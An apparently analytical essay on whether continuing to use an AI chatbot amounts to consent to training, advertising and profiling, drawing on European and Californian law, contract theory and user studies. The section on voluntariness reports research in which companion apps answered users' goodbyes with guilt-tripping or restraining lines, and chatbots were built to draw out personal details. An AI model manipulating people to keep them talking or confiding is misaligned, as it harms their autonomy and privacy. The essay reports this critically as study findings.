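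PPC Land cites research that found consent rates of 99% to 99.9% on European sites with this kind of payment barrier. These rates are weak evidence of what people are willing to permit, because they would be just as high whether hardly anyone minds being tracked or many people mind a little but nobody wants to pay a news site €5 a month. A free third option would help to separate the two explanations.

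Under OpenAI's policy, users who refuse personalisation keep the free service and get generic ads. They can also remove ads without paying, in exchange for fewer messages and the loss of tools such as image generation. Clara Westbrook, a lawyer whom Digiday interviewed, worries that users of the cheaper plans may feel pressured to upgrade. That is a fair complaint about ads but a weaker one about consent, because users can refuse personalisation without losing anything. The pressure is on people who don't want OpenAI to use even their current chat for advertising. OpenAI doesn't claim that they consented to this, so the legal question is whether its interests outweigh theirs.

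### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European regulator to take on AI agents seriously. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italian users' data. Replika had no real age checks, and the Garante reasoned that Luka couldn't rely, even implicitly, on a contract that children weren't able to make. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because at the time of the 2023 order the company hadn't identified a legal basis for its use of users' data.

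Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. It required OpenAI, as one condition for lifting the block, to stop citing its contract with users as its legal basis for training and to choose either consent or legitimate interests. OpenAI added a way to opt out of training, and the service returned in late April. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, in part for training on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis.

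A court in Rome annulled the ChatGPT fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the litigation tested how the Irish regulator's role as OpenAI's lead supervisor in the EU, which began in February 2024, affects national cases. The annulment was a victory for OpenAI, but it does little to support the case for continued use, because the Garante never insisted that OpenAI get consent for training. It objected that OpenAI had started training before working out its legal basis for doing so.

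### California's narrower use of a strict definition

California's consumer privacy law borrows much of the GDPR's definition of consent and spells out some of its consequences. Consent must be for "a narrowly defined particular purpose". Accepting general terms of use that describe data practices alongside unrelated matters doesn't count, and neither does hovering over, muting, pausing or closing content. Agreement that a company obtains through dark patterns doesn't count either.

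If Marta lived in Los Angeles, her provider couldn't meet this definition just by stating in its terms that using the service means agreeing. Any consent Anthropic got through its 2025 pop-up would also be doubtful under this definition.

But California requires consent much less often than this suggests. Businesses can generally collect and use adults' personal information as long as they give notice and let people opt out of certain practices, such as the sale of their data. They need consent mainly in particular situations, such as selling the data of someone under 16 or using information in ways its owner wouldn't reasonably expect. So if users ought to expect training on chats, a provider could train on Marta's without her consent and still comply with the law.

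### Does strict consent just mean more clicking?

After years of cookie banners, many Europeans click whatever makes the banner disappear. Critics conclude that strict rules have replaced one fiction of consent with another. If Marta clicks "Accept" without reading, the provider knows little more about her wishes than it did when she kept typing, but it now has a record that looks like proof of consent.

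The Board conceded much of this in its 2020 guidelines, acknowledging "click fatigue" and saying that people who see too many requests stop reading them. It said companies have to fix the problem because the GDPR makes them responsible for obtaining valid consent. It mentioned browser settings as one way to let people state their wishes once instead of on every site. The European Commission took up this idea in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes it proposed in November 2025. Under the proposal, people could refuse with a single click, and a site would have to wait six months after a refusal before asking again.

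A separate question gives people who care a way to say no, which continued use doesn't, though the critics are right that a careless click is poor evidence of consent. The GDPR also doesn't require a consent banner for everything. A provider can usually answer questions about recipes without asking for consent, and one clear question about training when Marta opened her account would give her less reason to tire of clicking than the banners she sees in a morning of reading the news.

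Another part of the Digital Omnibus could make even that question unnecessary. The Commission proposed a new article on using personal data for AI, which the EU's member states have been negotiating. On 21 September 2026, the privacy campaign group noyb published *AI*, which describes a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments meet. By noyb's account, the draft would automatically give companies an overriding legitimate interest when they use personal data "in the context of AI". This would cover old chats and data about people who had never been customers of an AI company, such as Marta's sister, whose emails are in Marta's inbox.

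noyb strongly opposes the change and calls it "digital expropriation", so its reading of the draft may be the least charitable one. The proposal was still with the Council at that point, and the European Parliament would also have to agree to it. On noyb's account, the change would leave companies with much less need to ask for consent, whatever the GDPR says consent is.

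## Can people agree to terms they have not read or understood?

Marta has never opened her provider's terms, which makes her a typical customer. *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts* (Feldman, 2014) reports that most scholars think about 99% of American contracts consist largely of standard forms. If people couldn't agree to terms they hadn't read, few would have a valid agreement with their bank, airline or phone company. Anyone who thinks Marta can't have agreed because she doesn't know the terms has to explain how her case differs from those, or accept that those agreements are in doubt too.

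### The sealed envelope

In *Consenting to Form Contracts*, the legal theorist Randy Barnett (2002) argues that people can consent to terms they haven't read. On his theory, a contract rests on the "manifested intention to be legally bound", and a person can show that intention without knowing the details of what will bind her. He thinks clicking "I agree" without reading is much like promising to do whatever your closest friend has written in a sealed envelope. You know you have made a promise, even though you don't know what it requires.

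Barnett therefore approves of *Hill v. Gateway 2000*, a ruling that many scholars dislike. A couple bought a Gateway computer that came with the company's terms in the box, and the court held that they had accepted the terms by keeping the computer for more than 30 days. AI companies use similar reasoning when they treat continued use as acceptance of new terms.

Barnett looks at outward signs because a test based on private intentions would be easy to abuse. If a customer could escape a contract by proving that she secretly didn't mean it, she could enforce the deal when it went well and escape it when it went badly. But Barnett (2011), in *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent*, accepts an exception when someone knows what the other party actually understood. That person can't rely on what the other party's conduct would normally mean.

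Providers know that most users haven't read their terms. Barnett could answer that the users know it too, just as the man and his friend both know that he hasn't looked in the envelope. That answer works well for a user who clicks "I agree" and thinks "whatever it says, fine". It doesn't work for a user who never realises that she has accepted any terms, and asking a follow-up question about stew isn't much like accepting terms. So Barnett's argument is much stronger for consent by clicking a sign-up button than for consent by continued use.

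A provider can also update its terms after Marta accepts them, whereas the friend can't change what she wrote after he promises. If continued use counts as acceptance, Marta accepts the new terms with her next message, possibly without knowing that they have changed.

### Blanket assent

The man presumably doesn't have to follow an instruction in the envelope to rob a bank. Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the American commercial code's rules on sales, proposed a similar limit for standard forms. In a passage that Feldman quotes, he admits that "so far as concerns the specific, there is no assent at all" to the fine print. In his view, customers agree to the few terms they bargained over, such as the price, and to the general type of deal. They also give "blanket assent" to any other terms that aren't unreasonable or indecent and don't undercut what they bargained for.

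This compromise is attractive because customers don't have to read forty pages and companies can't hide anything outrageous in them. Feldman found that courts in only two states, Iowa and Tennessee, had explicitly adopted it, though he thinks it has influenced the rule that lets judges refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms.

Marta didn't bargain over any terms, but she knows the type of deal she has, which is free answers from a machine. Training on her conversations doesn't make those answers worse. Under Llewellyn's rule, then, she has agreed to training unless it is unreasonable, and people who disagree about training will disagree about that too.

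Under a related but more factual test in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a customer hasn't agreed to a term in a standard form if the company has reason to believe that she would have rejected the agreement had she known the term was there. Most training clauses would pass this test, because many users who dislike training would still want the agent. But a provider that offers an opt-out has shown that it can supply the agent without the training, so it would be fairer to ask whether those users would have agreed to training if asked about it separately.

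Other scholars disagree about which terms people consent to. *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts* (Ching, 2024) describes answers ranging from everything except the "radically unexpected" to only what the parties specifically negotiated. Ching argues that customers consent to pay the market price. A provider could try to adapt this argument by treating conversations as the market price of a free chatbot, since the six large American developers all appeared to train on them by default. However, people usually know when they are paying a price, and chatbot users may not know that their conversations are used for training.

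### Radin's objection

The law professor Margaret Jane Radin made the best-known case against unread terms in her 2013 book *Boilerplate*. She restates it in *Of Priors and Disconnects* (Radin, 2014), a reply to a reviewer. When a court enforces a contract, it uses state power against someone. The usual justification is that both sides voluntarily agreed to an exchange that benefits them. Radin thinks mass-market fine print stretches this justification "beyond the breaking point".

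Radin places agreements on a continuum and doesn't require perfect understanding, which perhaps no real contract has ever involved. She considers some agreements indefensible, including those with clauses that people don't know exist or that leave them with no workable remedy. A user like Marta could easily be unaware of a training clause. The provider already has her messages and doesn't need a court's help to use them, so it would rely on the clause mainly as a defence if she complained. Radin would probably object to that too, since she mainly criticises fine print that takes away people's rights.

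The reviewer, Michelle Boardman, thinks consumers do agree to the fine print, "knowing it is there, that it remains unread". They expect to gain from some of it and assume that it doesn't differ greatly from what they imagine. In her view, adults agree to a trade if they make it, prefer it to not trading, and haven't been coerced or deceived. Radin replies that she knows of no research showing that people's assumptions about fine print are generally right, and that somebody would have to check market by market.

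Boardman seems right about many purchases. Someone who buys a toaster can have a decent idea of what is in the warranty without reading it. Her argument is weaker for AI agents, which are new and differ a lot from one company to the next.

Some defenders of standard terms rely on their benefits instead. Nancy Kim's *Boilerplate and Consent* (2014) discusses Omri Ben-Shahar's argument that standard terms lower companies' costs and therefore prices. This may well be true, but it defends the arrangement without showing that anyone agreed to it, as do most appeals to hypothetical consent.

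Feldman accuses Radin of reviving the discredited idea that a contract depends on what people privately think. But he also points out an argument she missed, based on the law's own reasonable-person test. A reasonable company that knows its customers hardly ever read its terms wouldn't necessarily take their acceptance as agreement to all of them.

People are also hard to blame for not reading. Wayne Barnes defends standard forms in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, against critics who say that customers know too little to consent. Yet his *Defending Form Contract Consent* calls reading the terms "most likely irrational" for consumers. Simmons and Puryear both excuse people whose ignorance isn't their own fault. If a sensible person wouldn't read the terms, a provider can't easily blame Marta for skipping them.

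### Do a few readers protect everyone else?

Another reply to Radin doesn't depend on what Marta knows. If enough careful customers read the terms and buy elsewhere when the terms are bad, companies will have to offer decent terms to everybody. Economists call this the informed-minority hypothesis. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested whether such a minority exists by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

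Showing people the terms doesn't seem to help much. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided. This second finding counts especially against the hypothesis that readers discipline companies, since they can't do so if they buy the product anyway. They may not have understood the terms, or they may not have cared.

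The software company PC Pitstop used its licence to offer a possible reward to anyone who read that far and got in touch. It took four months for someone to claim the $1,000, according to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014).

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it should have taken about half an hour to read. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes. 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed clauses under which NameDrop would share their data with the National Security Agency and their employers, and they would give up their first-born child as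 payment.

Students may be less careful in a university experiment than when they deal with a real company, but the study still shows how little an acceptance rate can prove. Nobody thinks those students gave up their future children, and both Barnett and Llewellyn could explain why not. The clause about employers is more interesting because it is unpleasant but not absurd, and a company might want it.

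Perhaps a minority protects everyone else by complaining. *Consumer Activism* (2020) proposes replacing the informed minority with this "crusading minority". Journalists and campaigners do read AI companies' policies and publicise the changes, as they did with Anthropic's pop-up in 2025. But they haven't made opt-in training the norm, and Anthropic moved in the opposite direction.

AI agents could also make terms easier to read. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms, since opening them took almost no effort. Marta could now ask her agent to list the three clauses she is most likely to dislike. That weakens her excuse a little, but she would first have to suspect there was something to ask about.

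Ayres and Schwartz suggest that a company find out what its customers expect and warn them only about terms that are worse. Such a warning could be short enough to read, but someone would have to measure what users expect.

### What ChatGPT users expect

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT, most of whom had free accounts. Men, Democrats and graduates made up a larger share of the sample than of the country as a whole.

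Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered them more sensitive than emails but less so than phone calls. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. When asked whether their chats would stay private, they answered 40 on average, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

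The average user doubted that her chats would stay private, which gives Boardman some support. But someone can doubt this because she worries about hackers and not know that the provider trains on her words. The survey measured concerns and expectations, not whether people knew about the training setting, the memory feature or the staff who may read conversations.

Interviews give a rougher idea of what users know. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which some users misunderstood how providers process and keep their data. In interviews from 2025, users worried about whether they could permanently delete their chats. A 2025 analysis of 2.5 million Reddit posts found that ChatGPT users became more aware of privacy after reported security incidents and the release of controversial features. If awareness keeps growing, the argument that a user should have known how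 her data would be used will become stronger, though users don't necessarily learn about training from news of a breach.

Tran and colleagues also had each participant rate 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an organisation. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone had asked for the user's consent. On average, participants rated the sharing 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness.

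The purpose for which conversations were used made no detectable difference. Participants objected about as much to using them to train future models as to using them for personalised advertising or to study the risks of AI. This is some evidence against the view that people give separate permission for each use. But someone who reads 30 scenarios with seven changing details may stop noticing some of the details. All the scenarios also involved passing conversations to some organisation, so they didn't directly test a provider's use of its own users' chats.

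The paper stresses informed consent, but its results suggest that asking for consent adds little beyond giving notice. Scenarios in which nobody had informed the user scored about 4 points lower than those in which someone had asked for her consent in advance. Scenarios in which someone had only told her that they had collected the data scored almost the same as those with a request. However, the scenarios didn't specify whether the user had agreed to the request, and even with a request, anonymous data and no identifying details, the typical rating was only about 41. The ratings therefore don't amount to permission in either case, which weakens any argument a defender of continued use could draw from them that clear notice is enough.

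The most encouraging results for providers come from asking people what they would trade. The table shows their average willingness to let a chatbot have each kind of data, where 50 is neutral.

| Data | For more personalised answers | For a plan worth $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| Access to their device | 21.4 | 26.7 |

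According to the paper's summary, respondents "uniformly rejected" sharing personal data, but on average they were willing to share their chats. They would probably be comfortable with an agent that remembers Marta's diabetes when she asks for a recipe. That doesn't show they would accept training, which mostly benefits the provider and other users. They were far less willing to share their email, which is a problem for any provider that assumes people who chat with an agent will also want to connect their accounts to it.

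### What carrying on reveals

Economists often prefer to judge people's values by what they do rather than what they say, an approach called revealed preference. Nearly half of Tran's participants had told ChatGPT about their health while doubting that the information would stay private. An economist could conclude that they value the advice more than the privacy. This argument has some merit, because people can complain about privacy in a survey without giving anything up, and those who can't bear a risk usually find a way to avoid it.

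Draper and Turow offer a different explanation in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019). They argue that many people want to control what companies know about them but feel they can't. These people carry on because they think objecting is pointless. Draper and Turow also blame companies for encouraging this feeling, for example with jargon and misleading labels such as "privacy policy". An earlier survey by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), found that 58% of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little.

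In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), Daniel Solove criticises the economists' inference. The supposed paradox is that people say they value privacy but give their data away. Solove thinks the two are compatible, because sharing something is a decision about a particular risk in a particular situation, and reveals little about how much a person values privacy in general. Marta might tell an agent about her diabetes because she urgently wants to know what to eat, and still care a great deal about who else finds out. Solove also argues that people deal with too many companies to manage their privacy one decision at a time.

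An experiment could help show whether people keep talking to an AI agent because they don't mind how their data is used or because they feel resigned to it. A provider could offer randomly chosen users a free switch that stops it from using their conversations for anything except answering them, with no loss of features. Some would see only the provider's usual assurance that the switch works, while others would also see convincing evidence, such as an independent auditor's report. If people don't mind the data use, few in either group would use the switch. If they are resigned to it, many more would use the switch in the group that saw the evidence.

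If users carried on because they didn't trust the old switch, their continued use never showed that they were content with what the company did with their data. An economist could fairly reply that more people choose a switch they trust because it is a better product, but that would still mean that trust affected their choice.

The experiment wouldn't show how strongly people felt, because even a mild preference is enough reason to refuse when refusing is free. Charging some of them a small fee to refuse would help measure this. But consent doesn't depend on strong feelings. Someone who would refuse if refusing were free and reliable hasn't consented just because she wouldn't pay $5 a month to refuse.

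### Would ordinary people say that Marta consented?

Roseanna Sommers found in *Commonsense Consent* (2020) that most people's idea of consent is much looser than philosophers'. American survey participants read short stories in which someone agrees to something because of a lie. In one, a seller falsely tells homebuyers that a house has no termite problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the buyers' consent to the purchase at 73 on average. In another, a woman who refuses to sleep with married men sleeps with one who lied to her about being married. Participants rated her consent at 77 on average, although they rated the wrongness of the man's behaviour at 85.

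The average rating was lower, at 42, when a surgeon lied about insurance coverage to get a patient to agree to a bunion operation. But it was only 8 when he told her the truth, she refused, and he operated anyway. So participants gave some weight to an agreement even when it was based on a lie. They gave less weight to agreement obtained by threats or by intoxicating the other person.

Sommers suggests that people distinguish lies about the nature of an act, such as saying that poison is sugar, from lies about a side issue, such as misstating the price of surgery. It is hard to say what belongs to the nature of an act without first deciding what people consented to. Sommers (2023) tries to solve this problem in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* with tests of how people describe actions.

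*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) reports that people judge whether consent is valid by whether someone is *capable* of making an autonomous decision, not by whether she actually makes one. This helps explain why unread contracts seem binding to so many people. Marta, for example, is a competent adult who could have read the terms. A commentator on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, objects to using this idea to defend terms that customers couldn't realistically see before buying, and calls the capacity for informed consent in those cases "science fiction". The objection is weaker for a chatbot's terms, which are usually a click away.

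Sommers says that surveys can't settle what is morally right. They are still useful evidence about what people's behaviour means. On the behavioural view, consent needs a sign that both sides understand, and if nearly everybody treats clicking "I agree" as agreement to the fine print, that helps to make the click such a sign. Surveys are much weaker evidence that an ignorant or deceived person has succeeded in giving permission, because people can call something "consent" without excusing the deception. Sommers's participants did this when they judged that the man who lied about his marriage had behaved very badly.

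The people in Sommers's stories also explicitly said yes to the act in question, whereas Marta has never said yes to training. If ordinary people care about the nature of the act, they may well say that she agreed to a conversation, which is a different act from training a model. Sommers's method could easily test this by comparing a story in which the user clicks a button with one in which she only keeps typing.

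The public's loose idea of consent could also discourage users from complaining. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that people tend to treat a contract's terms as binding even when a company has deceived them into signing it. Telling them about consumer protection law only partly changed their minds. Few complaints about training therefore don't show that users are happy with it, because some may think they have already agreed.

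### What unread terms could cover

Blanket assent works best for terms that almost nobody would refuse, such as storing a conversation so that the user can return to it. Marta expected to find the recipe where she left it. If she clicked "I agree" when she signed up, that can reasonably cover this storage, along with routine uses such as checking for abuse. It doesn't mean she agreed to let the provider keep everything forever.

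Consent to training is harder to judge. For the recipe, a defender can say that the term is common, the risk to Marta is tiny and the setting lets her refuse. If she signed up through a screen that clearly said she was accepting terms, Llewellyn's rule could plausibly cover it. The diagnosis is different, because many people who would happily donate a stew recipe would want a say about their medical history. If she never clicked to accept the terms, continued use alone is much weaker evidence of consent for either message.

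How much permission advertising needs depends on what the provider uses to choose the ads. People are used to seeing ads on free services, so a generic ad for a casserole dish needs little or no permission. Searching through a user's past conversations to decide what to sell her needs more. Tran's participants gave an average of 47 out of 100 when asked if they would let companies use their chat history to improve product recommendations, and their answers varied widely. A provider that treated silence as consent would be wrong about a large share of them.

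## Is carrying on voluntary when the agent encourages it?

Even a user who has read every term gives valid consent only if she is free to refuse. When a provider treats continued use as consent, it is harder to show that she was free to refuse, because the agent can prompt her to continue. Unlike a paper contract, an agent asks questions and offers to do more, so the user's next message may be only a reply to it, not a sign that she agrees to the terms.

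Carrying on can fail to be voluntary in three ways. *Pressure* makes it uncomfortable for a user to stop at a particular moment. *Dependence* makes her want to continue because of her earlier use, perhaps against her better judgement. *What she would lose by stopping* can keep her using an agent that she doesn't even like.

### Saying goodbye

The best evidence on pressure to keep talking comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers studied six popular apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. An OpenAI model played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent the companion a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times for each app.

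In the first five apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' standards, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes.

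| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Example from the experiment | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 |
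| Physical restraint | 13% | "No, you're not going" | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 |

"One more thing" worked best at keeping people in the conversation. After it, people sent about 16 times as many messages as after a neutral goodbye (the paper's figure is up to 14) and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. In a later experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after fifteen, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

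Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once. In these, 75.4% of people said again that they were leaving, 42.8% were polite to the chatbot, 30.5% were curious and 14.8% objected.

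If every further message counts as accepting a provider's new terms, a user could accept them by typing "I'm leaving now."

Participants in the study said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may not have minded staying for another minute. The study also doesn't show that the companies intended these replies. Users create Character.ai's characters, and some may have made theirs clingy on purpose. The results are also weak evidence about general assistants like Marta's, which the researchers left out.

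### Confiding in an agent

An agent can also affect what people reveal while they stay. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes chatbots that researchers built to draw out personal details. Thirty-nine of 40 people disclosed something personal to a chatbot that stressed the benefits to the user, and 40 of 43 did so to one that relied on friendly give-and-take. Only 12 of 50 did so on a plain form, though the researchers tested the form in a separate experiment.

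Ordinary warmth seems to matter less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which people felt only about 2.5 points more comfortable, on a 100-point scale, sharing personal information with friendlier versions of an AI model than with colder ones. The average was 68, so people were fairly willing to confide in any version. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments in which people disclosed more after a chatbot had "disclosed" something about itself, though the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. A sympathetic manner doesn't control people, either. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found that varying the personality of a chatbot that discussed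 a charity changed people's feelings and trust, but their donations didn't differ overall.

People can confide in an agent without mistaking it for a friend. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Most thought it couldn't care about them or share their feelings. They still told it more than they otherwise would have, because it understood their situation in detail and was helpful, though interviews can't measure how much more. Marta's case seems very similar, since she mentioned her diagnosis to get a useful answer about stew.

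A good doctor encourages patients to talk, and we don't usually think this invalidates their consent to treatment. But patients confide in the doctor to get treated. Likewise, if an agent's understanding manner leads Marta to reveal more, that shows she wanted better help, and it would be odd for the provider to treat the extra detail as extra permission.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is also the most careful test of whether a friendly agent makes people dependent. The researchers made five versions of one model, from cold to very friendly, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

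At first, people found the friendlier versions of the agent 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. In 23% of all participants, sadness at parting grew while liking for the agent fell, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependency. In 45%, both grew.

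The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who get a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person will show the worrying pattern. The effect is small, but among a million users it would mean about 43,000 more people. The trial couldn't show whether participants would have struggled to stop, because they were all following a schedule. The researchers detected no benefit or harm to people's emotional and social health from the friendlier versions.

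Other studies give a mixed picture:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, they found no significant difference in loneliness or social health.
- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, so the usage may not have been the cause. Dependence was low on average. People who heard an emotionally engaging voice were *less* dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. They also talked for about 40% longer, though, and the adjustment could hide any harm that came from the extra time.
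- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users and to confide more later. The researchers found no direct link between earlier use and later well-being, only very small indirect ones. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using the app.

So most users probably aren't dependent, and many can leave. Attachment doesn't invalidate consent either, since people can make good decisions about things they love. Puryear's exception for people who want to stay because manipulation bypassed their reason would cover few of these users. But if someone keeps returning to an agent she likes less and less, that is weak evidence that she approves of the arrangement, let alone of what happens to her data.

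### What it costs to leave

Marta's agent might remember her diagnosis, the foods she avoids and the recipes she liked. If she switched to another agent, she would have to explain all this again. If she had connected her email and calendar, she would also have to set up again any tasks the old agent was doing for her. This inconvenience is real but ordinary, a bit like changing banks. It is much less serious than the extremely bad consequences that Simmons thinks would stop silence from counting as consent. Memory may not create much emotional attachment either. It had mostly null effects in Kirk's trial, although participants had little to lose after only a month of short chats.

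Companies can also make leaving harder than it needs to be. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on social media sites that made people confirm a deletion request by email, or let them delete their accounts only from a desktop browser.

How hard it is to leave matters most when leaving is the only way to refuse. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep the service, so the difficulty of leaving has little effect on that choice. But if she rejects OpenAI's new terms, she has to stop using ChatGPT. That is easy in her first week and much harder after three years, when the agent handles half her correspondence. New terms therefore put the most pressure on long-time users, whose continued use looks like the clearest agreement.

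An employer or school can remove the choice almost entirely. If Marta's employer requires her to use an agent, she has to message it to keep her job. Being able to resign doesn't make her use of it consent, just as Hume's man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on a ship he could leave only by leaping into the sea. The employer may have accepted the provider's terms, which might settle what happens to the company's documents. But the employer's acceptance is a much weaker justification for using what Marta says about her diabetes when she asks for help with a sick-leave form. A pupil has even less choice because she can't resign from school.

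### The unlocked phone

Experiments suggest that people are bad at judging how easy it is to refuse a request, so someone reading a transcript may overestimate how easily the user could have stopped. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, had an experimenter ask 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room "to check for some things". All but three agreed. The researchers asked another group to imagine the same request from the same experimenter. Only 27.6% of them thought they would agree, and 14.1% thought a reasonable person would.

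The students who faced the request also felt less free to refuse, rating their freedom at 3.3 out of 7, while the people who imagined it expected 4.1. In a second study, telling people that they could refuse made no significant difference to how many agreed or how free they felt. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons rather than because they don't know their rights. The students may have trusted a university more than they would trust a stranger, but the researchers found a similar gap between predictions and how often Los Angeles motorists consented to police searches.

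Judges who ask whether a reasonable user was free to leave may underestimate the pressure, just as the people who only imagined the request did. Ignoring a chatbot is presumably easier than refusing a person standing in front of you, and nobody seems to have repeated the phone experiment with an AI agent. But the polite replies in the goodbye study suggest that some of the social pressure remains.

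This also complicates having the agent ask in the chat whether the provider may train on the conversation, a remedy that European regulators would probably accept. Marta might say yes to a friendly agent that has just helped her, much as the students said yes to the experimenter. A plain screen with two buttons of equal size would put less pressure on her. The experiment with the form also suggests this, since most people who saw the form withheld their personal information.

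### Children and people in crisis

Some users may not be competent to consent, even if the provider asks gently. According to a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, about three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month. Competence depends on the decision. A fourteen-year-old can decide to ask for help with her homework, but she may not be able to judge what it means for a company to keep her account of a family argument for years. If she can't judge that, she can't consent to it by ticking a box or continuing to chat.

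An adult who tells an agent that she wants to die may also be unable to think about data use at that moment. Her next message is a request for help. The provider needs to process the message, and perhaps have a person read it, but can justify this by her need without claiming that she agreed. The provider could leave the conversation out of training unless she gives permission when she is well.

A crisis is also a time when encouraging someone to stay can be right. A helpline counsellor might beg a caller not to hang up, and we wouldn't call that manipulation even if the counsellor made the caller feel guilty about her family. Whether an AI agent should do the same depends on how well it can help. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companion apps often gave inadequate or harmful replies to people in crisis.

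### Friends also ask people to stay

A defender of continued use can object that enjoyment, habit and good design don't coerce anybody. People return to a good café because they like it and out of habit. A friend says "stay for one more drink", and a therapist encourages a patient to come back next week. If these invitations don't make staying or returning involuntary, it's hard to see why an agent's would. Companion apps can also do people good, and De Freitas's own earlier research found that they reduce loneliness.

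I'd be wrong to deny the force of this for most conversations.

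## Does agreeing to talk include agreeing to be profiled?

Someone who freely keeps talking to an agent decides what to tell it, but she has much less control over what a system can work out from her words. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) calls what she tells it *disclosure* and what a system can work out *exposure*. Marta disclosed her diabetes and may have exposed her worries about money.

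### From a stew to a diagnosis

Suppose Marta had never mentioned diabetes. She asks for the stew recipe, and a few weeks later she reopens the thread to ask whether she is "still allowed" potatoes. The next day she wants a birthday cake without sugar. She also asks which cut of lamb is cheapest, and she sends most of these messages at about 3 a.m. A system could turn them into a profile in four steps:

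1. It records what she did, such as asking about potatoes and writing at night.
2. It interprets each fact using general knowledge. People with diabetes often limit starch and sugar, "allowed" suggests a doctor's orders, and someone awake at 3 a.m. may be worried.
3. It combines the clues.
4. It stores a conclusion, such as "probably has diabetes", which it can use later without rereading the messages.

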